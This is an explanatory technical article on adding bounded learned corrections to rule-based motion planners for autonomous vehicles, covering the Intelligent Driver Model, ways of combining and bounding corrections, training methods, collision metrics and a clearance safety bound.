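# Learned corrections to a rule-based driving plan: design, safety arguments and evidence on collisions

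## Nominal plans, learned corrections and how collisions are counted

A learned correction, also called a residual, is a small adjustment that a trained model adds to the output of an autonomous vehicle's existing motion planner, the base planner. The base planner usually works by hand-written rules or classical control methods, and the plan it would issue on its own is the nominal plan. Some developers instead build a learned replacement, a model that outputs the whole plan without a base planner.

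Advocates of corrections argue that a small, limited change to a plan that already avoids collisions preserves most of that plan's safety, whereas a learned replacement does not start from such a plan. If they are right, a corrected planner should collide no more often than its base planner, and less often than a learned replacement in the same traffic.

### What a planner receives and outputs

A motion planner sits between the software that perceives the road and the controllers that work the pedals and steering. It receives a route and usually a map, along with the vehicle's own position and speed and the positions, speeds and predicted movements of other road users. It uses these to compute a trajectory, which is the sequence of positions, headings and speeds the vehicle should have over the next few seconds. A waypoint is one timed position on a trajectory. Some planners output acceleration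 and steering commands instead of a trajectory.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into route planning, behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning. It treats trajectory planning as an optimisation problem in which the planner looks for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost, provided that the vehicle can physically carry them out and every state along the way is outside any obstacle.

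*A Survey on Hybrid Motion Planning Methods for Automated Driving Systems* (Alipour Sormoli, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a trajectory, which specifies when the car reaches each point, from a path, which specifies only the shape of the route. Timing matters as much as shape, because if two cars take the same path through a junction two seconds apart, a crossing lorry might hit only one of them. Sensors deliver new data roughly every 100 milliseconds, so a planner has to produce a new plan about ten times a second.

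Classical planners fall into a few families. Car-following rules compute an acceleration from the gap and the speed difference to the vehicle ahead. They need little computation, but *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that they look only a short way into the future. Search methods build a graph out of short precomputed manoeuvres and find the best-scoring route through it. A finer graph gives a smoother result, but the computation rises steeply. Sampling methods generate candidate trajectories, discard those that would collide with something and keep the best-scoring of the rest. Optimisation methods adjust a trajectory in continuous space, which makes it smoother, but they need heavy computation and the result can change sharply from one planning cycle to the next. Potential-field planners treat the goal as attracting the vehicle and obstacles as repelling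 it, and can get stuck where the two forces cancel.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The car-following rule that turns up most often in this field is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published in 2000, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It gives the acceleration of a car as

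acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

where the desired gap d is

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead and Δv the rate at which that gap closes. The settings are a maximum acceleration a, a comfortable deceleration b, a standstill gap s₀, a time headway T and an exponent δ. The term in v₀ reduces the car's acceleration as it nears the desired speed. The term in d makes the car brake when the gap is too short for its speed.

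Treiber and colleagues give typical values of 120 km/h for v₀, 1.6 seconds for T, 0.73 m/s² for a, 1.67 m/s² for b, 4 for δ and 2 metres for s₀. For a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 metres behind another travelling at 18 m/s, the desired gap is 2 + 32 + 18.1, or 52.1 metres, which is longer than the actual gap. The speed term is 0.6⁴, or 0.13, and the gap term is (52.1/40)², or 1.70. The acceleration is therefore 0.73 × (1 − 0.13 − 1.70), or about −0.60 m/s², which means the car brakes gently.

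The IDM's behaviour near a stationary obstacle explains its appeal as a base planner. A car at speed v with s metres left needs a steady deceleration of at least v²/(2s) to stop in time. At high approach speeds, the IDM brakes at roughly the square of that figure divided by b. At 20 m/s with 150 metres left, the car needs 1.33 m/s² and the model applies about 1.1. At 80 metres, it needs 2.5 m/s² and the model applies about 3.7. The model brakes lightly when there is room and harder than necessary when there is not, which is why Treiber and colleagues call it collision-free. That property covers only the vehicle directly ahead in a single lane, not a car cutting in from the side or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

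The IDM sets only a vehicle's speed, so a planner needs something else to decide where the vehicle goes. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, in which a graph search picks a sequence of lanes and the IDM sets the speed along their centreline.

### Adding a correction

The structure is a sum:

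final plan = nominal plan + correction

Suppose a model has learned that drivers in this situation usually brake a little less, and outputs a correction of +0.20 m/s². The final command is −0.60 + 0.20, or −0.40 m/s². If the car holds that value for two seconds and the car in front keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 36.8 metres, compared with 37.2 under the nominal plan, and the car is going 0.4 m/s faster. When the IDM runs again from this state, it outputs −0.35 m/s², whereas it would have output −0.14 from the uncorrected state. The base planner therefore offsets part of the correction at the next step, provided the correction does not grow to match.

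A correction bound is a hard limit on how far the correction can move the nominal plan. With a bound of 0.30 m/s², a model output of +0.50 m/s² is reduced to +0.30 m/s² before it is added to the plan. Without a bound, calling the corrections "small" only describes what the model has tended to output so far.

The learned correction can be added to commands, as here, or to waypoints. *Traffic expertise meets residual RL* (Sheng, Huang and Chen, 2024) adds a bounded learned action to the output of a conventional speed controller to smooth stop-and-go traffic. Dauner and colleagues shift only the waypoints more than two seconds ahead.

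"IDM plus residual" can also refer to a model of human driving. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) adds a residual acceleration to the IDM to account for how real drivers depart from the formula. That residual is a statistical description of drivers, and no vehicle acts on it. Sheng and colleagues use both kinds of residual in one system. One network corrects the IDM in the simulated traffic they train on, and another corrects the vehicle's own controller.

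### Correcting, replacing, choosing and filtering

Correction is one of several ways to use a learned model in planning, and the literature often groups them under one term. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark of recorded city driving, uses "hybrid" both for learned models that score classical candidates and for optimisers that repair a learned plan. The car-following example helps to distinguish these arrangements.

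*Correcting a plan.* The base planner computes −0.60 m/s², the model adds 0.20, and the vehicle brakes at 0.40.

*Replacing the planner.* The model takes in the scene and outputs −0.40, or another number depending on its training, without first computing −0.60. Developers train such models by imitation learning, where the model learns to reproduce recorded human driving, or by reinforcement learning, where it improves through trial and reward, usually in a simulator. Either method can also train a correction.

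*Choosing among candidate plans.* Rules propose, say, −1.0, −0.6 and −0.2, and a learned score selects −0.2. The model may choose badly, but it can only choose from what the rules propose. A planner can also choose without learning. The rule-based planner of Dauner and colleagues generates 15 proposals from five target speeds and three lateral positions, simulates each one and picks the best by a fixed formula.

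*Filtering a plan afterwards.* A safety filter runs after all the learned parts have finished. It checks the −0.40 against a stated constraint, such as a minimum gap, and changes or rejects the plan if it violates the constraint. If the filter rejects the plan, a simpler fallback plan or controller takes over, for instance one that brakes to a stop in lane. A filter can be added to any of the other arrangements.

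Working systems mix these, and the order of the parts matters. The hybrid planner of Dauner and colleagues chooses among its 15 proposals, and an emergency brake overrides the chosen one if it would collide within two seconds. The learned module adds its offsets to the later waypoints after this check, so the brake check is not a safety filter in the sense above. A collision count for such a planner reflects the whole combination. Measuring the correction's contribution requires running the same planner again with the correction switched off.

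### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares planned trajectories with a recording. The recorded vehicle moves as its human driver drove it, so a bad plan does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle moves as planned, usually in a simulator, and the planner must plan again from wherever it ends up. An open-loop test of the corrected car would compare −0.40 m/s² with the human driver's acceleration, then use the recorded gap for the next step. A closed-loop test would instead use the 36.8-metre gap that the correction produced.

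Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to how the tests are built: open-loop scores cover only the situations that the human driver got into, and they often penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the human made a different one. Closed-loop scores are also imperfect because they depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a trajectory into motion.

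The gap between open-loop and closed-loop results looks wide for collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM, which scores plans on recorded scenes, with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test. NAVSIM's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score, where 1 means the planners are ranked in the same order. The correlation for NAVSIM's collision sub-score was 0.45, which is hard to distinguish from chance with only eight planners. Bench2Drive's driving score also covers much besides collisions, so the result does not establish how well open-loop collisions predict closed-loop ones.

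A closed-loop test also needs other traffic, which can either replay a recording and ignore the vehicle under test or react to that vehicle. In nuPlan's reactive mode, other vehicles follow the IDM, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements. Dauner and colleagues criticize replayed cars as too aggressive, because they never yield, and IDM cars as unrealistically passive. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that a planner built on the IDM may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding cars follow the same model. This matters for learned corrections because the IDM is a common base planner.

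A planner's collision rate depends on how the traffic around it is simulated. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran one learned planner through eight-second simulations of difficult scenes. Its rate of collisions with other road users was 1.53% in replayed traffic, 2.33% among IDM cars and 1.45% among cars driven by the paper's own learned traffic model. The rate was 8.92% with another learned traffic model, which did not update its cars' movements as the scene unfolded.

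### Units of collision

Researchers report collisions per lap on race tracks, per kilometre on roads, per attempt in overtaking studies, and as a share of scenarios in benchmarks such as nuPlan. Open-loop tests use a different measure, which *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) defines as the share of planned trajectories on which the vehicle's outline overlaps that of another road user within a set time (2.5 or 5 seconds).

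| Measure | Divides by | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per lap | One circuit of a track | The track's length and how many rivals were near |
| Collisions per kilometre | Distance driven | How difficult that distance was |
| Collisions per overtaking attempt | One attempt to pass | All other driving, and passes the planner never tried |
| Share of scenarios without an at-fault collision | One short scene | Crashes that the test's rules blame on others |
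| Open-loop collision percentage | One planned trajectory | What would have happened had the vehicle driven it |

Collision rates measured in one unit can rarely be converted into another. A planner that crashed in 2% of 15-second scenes while averaging 10 m/s would cover 150 metres per scene and crash once every 7.5 kilometres on average. This wouldn't be a reliable estimate of its crash rate on ordinary roads, because benchmark designers select their scenes. The nuPlan team sorted its recordings into 73 scenario types because uneventful lane-following dominates ordinary driving data.

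The definition of a collision also varies. At-fault counts typically exclude crashes in which another car rear-ends a vehicle that has slowed down, but a correction that causes needless braking could produce more of these crashes. nuPlan's collision score for a scene can be 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.98 might mean full penalties in 2% of scenes or half penalties in 4%. In the closed-loop test of *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, scoring stops at the first collision, so a run can contain at most one, whereas a racing car may scrape the wall several times in a lap.

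Clearance is the smallest distance between the vehicle's body and any obstacle or road edge along a trajectory. It can reveal near misses in a test with too few crashes to compare. It needs to be read alongside progress, because a planner that keeps the vehicle parked has excellent clearance and no at-fault collisions.

A sound comparison runs the planner with and without the correction in the same test, using the same scenes, traffic and definition of a crash. Even then, the number of runs limits the conclusion. A planner with no collisions in 100 independent runs could still have a true collision rate of about 3% per run.

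## How a correction is built, limited and trained

Driving researchers borrowed the learned correction from work on robot arms. Two groups published the method independently in December 2018. Both wanted to improve existing controllers that worked well under expected conditions but often failed when conditions changed.

### The robot experiments of 2018

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, defined the corrected controller as

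final action = π(s) + f(s)

Here s is the state of the robot and the objects around it, π is the existing controller and f is a neural network. Training changes only f. Because π is fixed and its output is added to f's, calculating how to adjust f's weights doesn't require π's formula. The existing controller can therefore be any program, including one full of if-then rules and searches.

The group tried this on six simulated tasks, each with a base controller that had a known weakness. One controller pushed a block to a target almost perfectly on an ordinary table. When the researchers cut the friction to about a fifth, it succeeded in roughly 45% of trials and often failed by pushing the block off the table. With a trained correction, it succeeded almost every time. Another controller used a hook to drag a distant block closer. Noisy position readings reduced its success rate to about 15%,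 and the correction raised this to about 80%.

A network trained from scratch on the hook tasks hardly ever succeeded. On the pushing tasks, a network trained from scratch eventually matched the corrected controller, so there the base controller saved training time without improving the final result.

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) used a real robot arm to insert a block between two standing blocks without toppling them. A hand-designed controller moved the gripper to the gap, and a learned correction dealt with contact and friction. When the standing blocks were straight, the controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials both with and without the correction. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials without the correction and 15 of 20 with it, after about three hours of training on the robot.

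Both formulas let the correction use the robot's full range of action. Silver and colleagues describe a poor base controller as a source of "hints" that the network may largely override. A road vehicle's planner is usually much better than such a controller, and overriding it can cause a crash, so driving researchers focus more on how much the correction can change the plan.

### What the correction changes

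The most direct choice is to correct the commands. *RaceMOP* (Trumpp, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) corrects the steering angle and target speed of simulated one-tenth-scale racing cars, whose base planner uses a potential-field method. A correction of this kind lasts for one control step, which is a fiftieth of a second in *RaceMOP*, and then the base planner responds to the new situation.

Limiting a command does not directly limit where the vehicle goes. In an ordinary car with 2.7 metres between its axles, a constant steering offset of one degree shifts the car sideways in two seconds by about 1.3 metres at 10 m/s and about 5.2 metres at 20 m/s. The base planner would normally steer back, but how quickly depends on its design.

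Correcting waypoints makes the size of a change easier to judge, because an engineer can compare it in metres with the width of a lane. A developer can also leave some waypoints unchanged, as Dauner and colleagues do with those in the first two seconds. A related option is to correct the reference path and the speed separately. In *CLEAR* (2026), the learned part outputs sideways offsets at a few points along the path and a change in target speed, and a conventional controller turns the corrected path and speed into steering and pedal commands. The base plan in *CLEAR* comes from a learned model, not from rules.

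If a network moves each waypoint independently, the result can zigzag. Some developers therefore let it choose only the coefficients of a few smooth shapes. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, start from shapes of this form:

shift(ρ) = c₂ρ² + c₃ρ³ + c₄ρ⁴

where ρ runs from 0 at the present moment to 1 at the end of a four-second plan. There is one such formula for forward shifts and one for sideways shifts, so the network outputs six numbers, whereas a full set of 40 positions and headings would need 120. The shift and its rate of change are both zero at ρ = 0, which means that the corrected plan starts from the car's actual position and velocity. If c₂ is 1 metre and the other coefficients are zero, the plan moves 6 centimetres after one second, 25 centimetres after two and a full metre after four. The system then converts these shapes into its own trajectory code, which reproduces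 them only approximately.

Corrections can also use B-splines, which are smooth curves shaped by a few control points. *GASP* (2026), a planner for robot arms, adds learned offsets to the control points in the middle of a baseline curve and calculates those at both ends directly, so the correction cannot change the start or the finish.

B-splines also make it easy to limit a correction. Every point on the curve is a weighted average of control points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. If no control point moves more than half a metre, no point on the curve can move more than half a metre. *SanD-Planner* (2026), a navigation planner for mobile robots, relies on this property. Limiting separate waypoints does not guarantee this for the path between them.

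### How the two parts combine

Researchers mostly use four rules to combine a base command with a correction r:

| Rule | Final command |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | base + r |
| Scaled sum | base + ω × r, with ω between 0 and 1 |
| Clipped sum | base + ω × r, cut back to the nearest limit if it falls outside the vehicle's range |
| Truncated Gaussian | a random draw from a bell curve centred on base + ω × r, with the parts beyond the vehicle's limits removed |

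A plain or scaled sum can exceed the vehicle's limits. For example, if steering runs from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left), a base planner output of 0.9 plus a correction of 0.3 gives 1.2, which the car cannot execute.

One way to keep commands in range is to pass the sum of the base command and the correction through the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This distorts the base plan even when the correction is zero. A base steering command of 0.9 becomes 0.72, so the car would steer a fifth less than the base planner intended. At a base command of 0.1 the loss is only 0.3%, so the distortion is worst in the sharpest bends.

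*LIDAR-AD* (2026) avoids this by first applying the inverse function, atanh, to the starting command:

final command = tanh(atanh(starting command) + r)

With r at zero, 0.9 now stays 0.9. However, the effect of r depends on the starting command. An r of 0.3 moves a command of 0 to 0.29, but moves a command of 0.9 only to 0.94. In *LIDAR-AD*, the starting command is the one the car executed a moment earlier, not the output of a base planner.

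Clipping leaves the base command unchanged when the correction is zero, but it complicates reinforcement learning. To find better commands, the training algorithm has to try random variations, which it usually draws from a bell curve. If the curve has a centre of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of the draws exceed 1, and the car executes a steering command of exactly 1 for all of them. When the algorithm draws 1.3, it credits the reward to 1.3, although the car executed 1.

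Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) derives the bias that the mismatch introduces into the learning updates. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), on a skateboarding robot, describes a feedback loop in which out-of-range draws lead to updates that produce more of them. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), by Williams, Schlossman and colleagues, calls this drift "action windup" and adds a penalty to stop it.

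By contrast, *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats clipping as part of the environment. A draw of 1.3 is then a valid action with the same effect as 1, and the usual update is correct on average. The update is still noisy, because draws of 1.1 and 1.5 lead to the same reward and so give no information about which is better. In *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, Fujita and Maeda (2018) keep the clipping but change the update to account for it. They prove that their update is unbiased and less noisy than the usual one.

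The truncated Gaussian avoids the mismatch because the car can execute every value drawn from it. In RaceMOP, Trumpp and colleagues centre it on the base command plus half the learned correction. When the correction is zero, the peak of the curve is the base command, so a car that executes the peak follows the base planner. The average draw can still differ from the base command. In the example above, it is about 0.80 with the truncated Gaussian and 0.86 with clipping, so the truncated version departs further from the base plan on average during training. The truncated Gaussian nevertheless led to fewer crashes in their races, which a later section covers.

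### How developers limit the size of a correction

RaceMOP uses a truncated Gaussian whose cut-offs are the limits of the car's command range. The truncation keeps the final command within that range but does not otherwise limit how far the correction can move it from the base command.

A scale factor does not bound the correction either, unless something else limits the number it multiplies. With ω at 0.5, a correction of 4 still becomes 2. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large ω lets an untrained network's poor decisions disrupt early training, while a small one prevents a trained network from overriding the base planner when it should. The paper's method gradually removes the base planner during training.

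A simple way to make a true bound is to apply tanh to the correction alone:

correction = b × tanh(f)

The correction never exceeds b, and it is zero when f is zero. Limiting only the correction therefore doesn't distort the base plan, as squashing the whole sum does. If a network corrects forward and sideways positions separately, each with a bound of 1 metre, the combined shift can reach about 1.4 metres.

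A radial limiter treats the correction as a whole. It finds the waypoint that moves furthest and, if that shift exceeds the limit, divides the entire correction by the same number:

limited correction = r ÷ max(1, largest shift in r ÷ limit)

A limiter can reduce the size of a correction while preserving its shape. Liang and colleagues use a limiter of this kind, set at 1 metre and 0.2 radians of heading.

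Gates limit when a correction acts. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the correction by 0 or 1, so a gate value of 0 leaves the base action unchanged. People watched a humanoid robot stack trays and cups and insert a marker into a groove, and made small corrections when needed. The group trained the gate to recognise the five time steps before each intervention.

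The choice of those moments mattered. A gate trained on moments during interventions never opened in ten later runs without human help, presumably because the human had already changed the situation by the time those moments were recorded. The gate trained on earlier moments opened in all ten, but on the marker task it recognised only 17 of 36 new moments at which a person was about to step in. When a gate misses such a moment, the robot does what it would have done without a correction. In a car, a gate that opens suddenly could also make the plan jump. Singh and colleagues use minimum on and off times to prevent rapid switching.

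The factor can also vary continuously. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) adjust the control of simulated walking robots after faults such as weakened motors. The factor grows while performance stays poor and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step once performance recovers. They also cap the factor, the learned weights and the inputs, so the correction can never exceed the product of the three caps.

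Another gate in their system suppresses any correction that opposes the base action. That is reasonable for a robot whose weakened leg needs more of the same effort, but it would be a poor rule for a car because it would block learned braking whenever the base planner was accelerating.

Some methods only discourage large corrections. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, corrected human pilots' commands in simulated moon-landing and drone tasks. Their training algorithm aimed to minimize the average correction while keeping the reward, which was mainly for not crashing, above a set level. They note that without this preference for small changes, an assistant in a car could avoid every collision by cancelling the driver's commands and keeping the car still. Rare large corrections are still possible when the average is small, because the method does not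 limit the size of any single correction.

### Starting from the base planner's behaviour

An untrained neural network produces arbitrary outputs, which would damage a good plan. Silver and colleagues therefore set all the weights in its last layer to zero, so that it outputs zero in every state and the corrected controller starts out identical to the base controller. Liang and colleagues do the same with their driving planner. They also freeze the base, so training cannot alter it and a zero correction always recovers the original plan.

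These steps preserve the base behaviour only briefly. From the first trial, reinforcement learning adds random variations to the commands, even when the network's output is zero. Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and they adjust the correction to raise that estimate. Before the critic is trained, these adjustments can make a good controller worse.

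Silver and colleagues responded by training the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold before letting the correction change. Performance still dropped early in training, then recovered and surpassed that of the base controller. In a simulator, this drop only makes training take longer, but a car that learned on the road would drive worse than its base planner during that period.

### Training by imitation

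In imitation learning, the target for the correction is a difference:

target = human trajectory − nominal plan

In the car-following example from the previous section, the nominal acceleration is −0.60 m/s². If the human driver braked at 0.40 m/s², the target correction is +0.20 m/s². Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between its output and these targets over many recorded scenes.

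The differences are often tiny compared with the trajectory. Liang and colleagues first reconstruct a rough trajectory from camera images. This trajectory captures the manoeuvre but misses the recorded path by about 12 centimetres on average. The remaining difference is 1.4% of the size of the rough trajectory, so they rescale it before training so that errors in it still affect training.

*MomADv2* (2026) also trains a correction towards the human trajectory. No human trajectory exists when the car drives itself, so the system multiplies its correction by a learned, bounded factor to avoid overcorrecting.

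Squared error does not depend on what is near the car, so a correction that puts the car 20 centimetres too close to a cyclist counts the same as one that leaves 20 centimetres too much room. Imitation also works badly when the human and the base planner choose different manoeuvres. If the driver overtook the cyclist and the base planner waited behind, the target correction may be many metres, which is too large for a bounded correction to reproduce.

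### Training by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the base planner becomes part of the environment. Silver and colleagues express this by changing the rule for what happens next. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the correction r faces a new environment with

T_new(s, r, s′) = T(s, π(s) + r, s′)

The learning algorithm outputs the correction r, the environment adds the base action, and the robot or car executes the sum. Any standard reinforcement learning method can then train the correction without being modified. Schaff and Walter also give the network the base action as an input, so that the correction can depend on the command it changes.

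This arrangement ties a correction to the base planner it was trained with. If a network has learned to add 0.2 m/s² because the base planner accelerates too gently, and engineers later make the planner accelerate harder, the same addition may be too much. After such an update, the engineers need to retest the correction and perhaps retrain it.

The reward determines what the correction is trained to achieve. In RaceMOP, the car earns 0.1 points per metre and 0.5 points for overtaking, and loses 5 points for a collision. A collision therefore cancels the reward for 50 metres of progress. Abrupt commands and driving close to obstacles carry smaller penalties. Liang and colleagues train on about 17,000 scenes in which the base plan scored poorly and about 6,600 in which it scored well. In the scenes where it scored well, training only pulls the correction towards zero.

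The experiments of Singh and colleagues allow a comparison of the two training signals. Each method had 12 attempts per task:

| Task | Base controller | Correction trained to copy human corrections | Correction trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Tray stacking went worse with a correction trained to copy people than with no correction. The reward-trained correction also benefited from a narrower set of permitted movements, so the training signal does not explain the whole difference between the two methods. The sample of 12 attempts is also small. When the group gave both methods the same permitted movements, the copied corrections were typically almost four times as large as the reward-trained ones, but the group did not report success rates for that version.

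Some systems use a correction only during training. *Residual-Guided Lightweight Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Aware Trajectory Selection* (2026) adds bounded changes to candidate trajectories so that the algorithm can explore. The finished planner omits these changes and selects one of the original candidates, so it chooses among plans rather than correcting one.

### A worked example with four waypoints

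A car is travelling at 10 m/s in a straight lane, and a parked van juts into the lane ahead on the right. The nominal plan continues straight at constant speed, with a waypoint every half second. The model outputs a correction that slows the car and moves it left. A radial limiter stops any waypoint from moving more than 1 metre.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the distance forward and the second is the distance to the left, in metres.

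| Time | Nominal waypoint | Proposed correction | Length of proposed shift | Limited correction | Final waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5.0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0, 0.05 | 5.0, 0.05 |
| 1.0 s | 10.0, 0 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.1, 0.20 | 9.9, 0.20 |
| 1.5 s | 15.0, 0 | −0.8, 0.9 | 1.20 | −0.4, 0.45 | 14.6, 0.45 |
| 2.0 s | 20.0, 0 | −1.6, 1.2 | 2.00 | −0.8, 0.60 | 19.2, 0.60 |

The largest proposed shift is 2 metres, twice the limit, so the limiter halves every number in the correction, including a useful change. If the nominal plan would have passed the van with 0.3 metres to spare, the model's proposal would have increased the gap to about 1.5 metres, and the limited version increases it to 0.9.

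The next step is to check that the car can drive the result. The car covers 5.0, 4.9, 4.7 and 4.6 metres in successive half seconds, which correspond to speeds of 10, 9.8, 9.4 and 9.2 m/s. The strongest braking is (9.8 − 9.4) ÷ 0.5, or 0.8 m/s², well below the IDM's comfortable deceleration of 1.67 m/s².

The sideways speeds are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 m/s, so the sideways acceleration never exceeds 0.4 m/s². Dividing this by the square of the car's speed gives a curvature of at most about 0.005 per metre, which is a gentle bend with a radius of just over 200 metres. The headings also need updating, because the car now points up to 3 degrees to the left.

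To find out whether the tyres can hold the bend, the check can use the friction limit that Trumpp and colleagues build into their base planner. In terms of curvature, it is

maximum speed = √(friction coefficient × 9.81 ÷ curvature)

With their friction coefficient of 0.8, the car could take this bend at about 40 m/s, so 10 m/s is no problem.

Limiting each waypoint separately would have produced a worse plan. The first two corrections would stay as proposed, and the last two would each shrink to 1 metre. The car would then move back towards the van, from 0.75 metres to the left at 1.5 seconds to 0.6 metres at 2 seconds, and it would speed up again at 1.3 m/s². The model had proposed steady braking and a steady move to the left.

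A correction can also stay within the limit and still be impossible to drive. Suppose the model moves only the second waypoint, 1 metre to the left. The car would have to move a metre sideways in half a second and back in the next half second. This requires about 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration and a curvature of 0.08 per metre, for which the friction formula gives a maximum speed of 9.9 m/s. At 10 m/s the tyres would slide, so a planner needs this friction check even when every waypoint is within the limit.

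## Why a correction is thought safer than a learned replacement, and what a bound proves

Researchers give five main reasons for expecting a learned correction to be safer than a learned replacement. Only one, the limit on the correction's size, leads to a mathematical guarantee, which covers less than it seems to.

### The arguments and the replies to them

One argument for a correction is that its training starts from competent driving. A correction that starts at zero initially drives as well as the base planner, while a replacement trained by reinforcement learning first has to learn to stay on the road. In their 2026 racing paper, Trumpp and colleagues found that simulated cars with a base controller could drive from the first training step. By the end of training, however, these cars made almost the same progress as cars trained without one, which the group attributes to the correction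 having to keep overriding the base controller. On some unfamiliar tracks, the corrected cars also hit walls that the base controller alone avoided.

Another argument for a correction is that exploration, the random variation of commands during training, causes fewer crashes, which matters most when a vehicle learns on a real road. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the method to engine control, calls the training safer because exploration stays close to a proven controller.

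Staying close to the base also has a drawback, because a learner gets little information about situations it rarely enters. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example, a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A learner that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Similarly, a correction that never comes near a crash in training gets no data on how to avoid one.

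Advocates also argue that a correction has less to learn than a full replacement. Sheng and colleagues describe the correction as covering only the difference between the base controller's actions and the best ones. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the idea to a learned base, training corrections on difficult cases in order to preserve the base's general driving ability.

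But a small difference can still be complicated. Liang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in speed was rapid rather than smooth. The share was 0.1% in their rough trajectories and 61.4% in the corrections, which were far smaller. Rule-based planners can cause a similar problem, because their output may jump when they switch from one rule to another. A correction that aims for smooth driving then has to jump the other way at the same moment.

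The fourth argument is that a bound limits the correction's influence. Liang and colleagues say this about their own limiter, but add that it works "without guaranteeing improved reward or task-level safety". How much safety a limit provides depends on the distances involved, and the clearance bound below gives the exact relationship.

Finally, engineers can inspect, test and switch off a correction separately. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) freeze the original planner and add a correction through a gate, so closing the gate reproduces the original output exactly. By contrast, Trumpp and colleagues remove the base controller during training, and they concede that the finished network lacks the explicit constraints that engineers could verify in a classical controller.

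The main counterargument comes from software engineering. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on experience at Google to warn about "correction cascades", in which one model learns a small correction to another model's output. Each later improvement to the original model is harder to analyse because the correction depends on how that model used to behave. Eventually, improving either part can make the whole system worse, so testing the parts separately is not enough.

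Choosing between complete plans can also keep a system inspectable, without using corrections. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs a rule-based planner and a learned one side by side, and a separate module checks their trajectories and selects one. The checks reduced at-fault collisions from 25 for each planner alone to 16. Engineers can trace each decision to one planner's trajectory, which is harder when two outputs are added together.

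### The clearance bound

Suppose the nominal plan has clearance c, so every point on the car's body stays at least c from every obstacle and road edge. The correction moves no point on the body by more than r. Tracking error, which arises because the car follows the corrected plan imperfectly, moves no point by more than e.

Take one point on the body. Call its position p under the nominal plan, p′ under the corrected plan and p″ in reality, and let o be any point on an obstacle at the same moment. The direct distance from p to o cannot be longer than a detour through p′ and p″:

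c ≤ |p − o| ≤ |p − p′| + |p′ − p″| + |p″ − o| ≤ r + e + |p″ − o|

Rearranging this gives the bound:

actual clearance ≥ c − r − e

If the nominal clearance is 0.9 metres, the correction is at most 0.5 metres and the tracking error is at most 0.2 metres, the car keeps at least 0.2 metres of clearance. This holds however badly the network performs, because the calculation relies on nothing about the network except the limit on its output. A learned replacement has no such guarantee, because it has no nominal plan from which to measure a correction.

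The bound describes the worst case because its formula accounts for how far the correction can move the car, but not in which direction. In the parked-van example from the previous section, the nominal clearance was 0.3 metres and the correction was limited to 1 metre. The formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no clearance, even though the correction widened the gap to 0.9 metres.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

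- Obstacles are where the planner predicted. If a cyclist may be up to 0.4 metres from the predicted position, the guaranteed clearance falls by another 0.4 metres. The correction can itself upset a prediction, for instance by slowing the car and prompting the driver behind to overtake.
- The nominal plan is safe. If it already runs into something, c is zero and the bound is useless.
- The limit r covers movement in every direction, including forwards. A correction of +0.30 m/s² held for four seconds puts the car 2.4 metres further along the road than planned.
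- The tracking error e applies to the corrected plan. A sharper manoeuvre is harder to follow, so an error measured on nominal plans may be too low.
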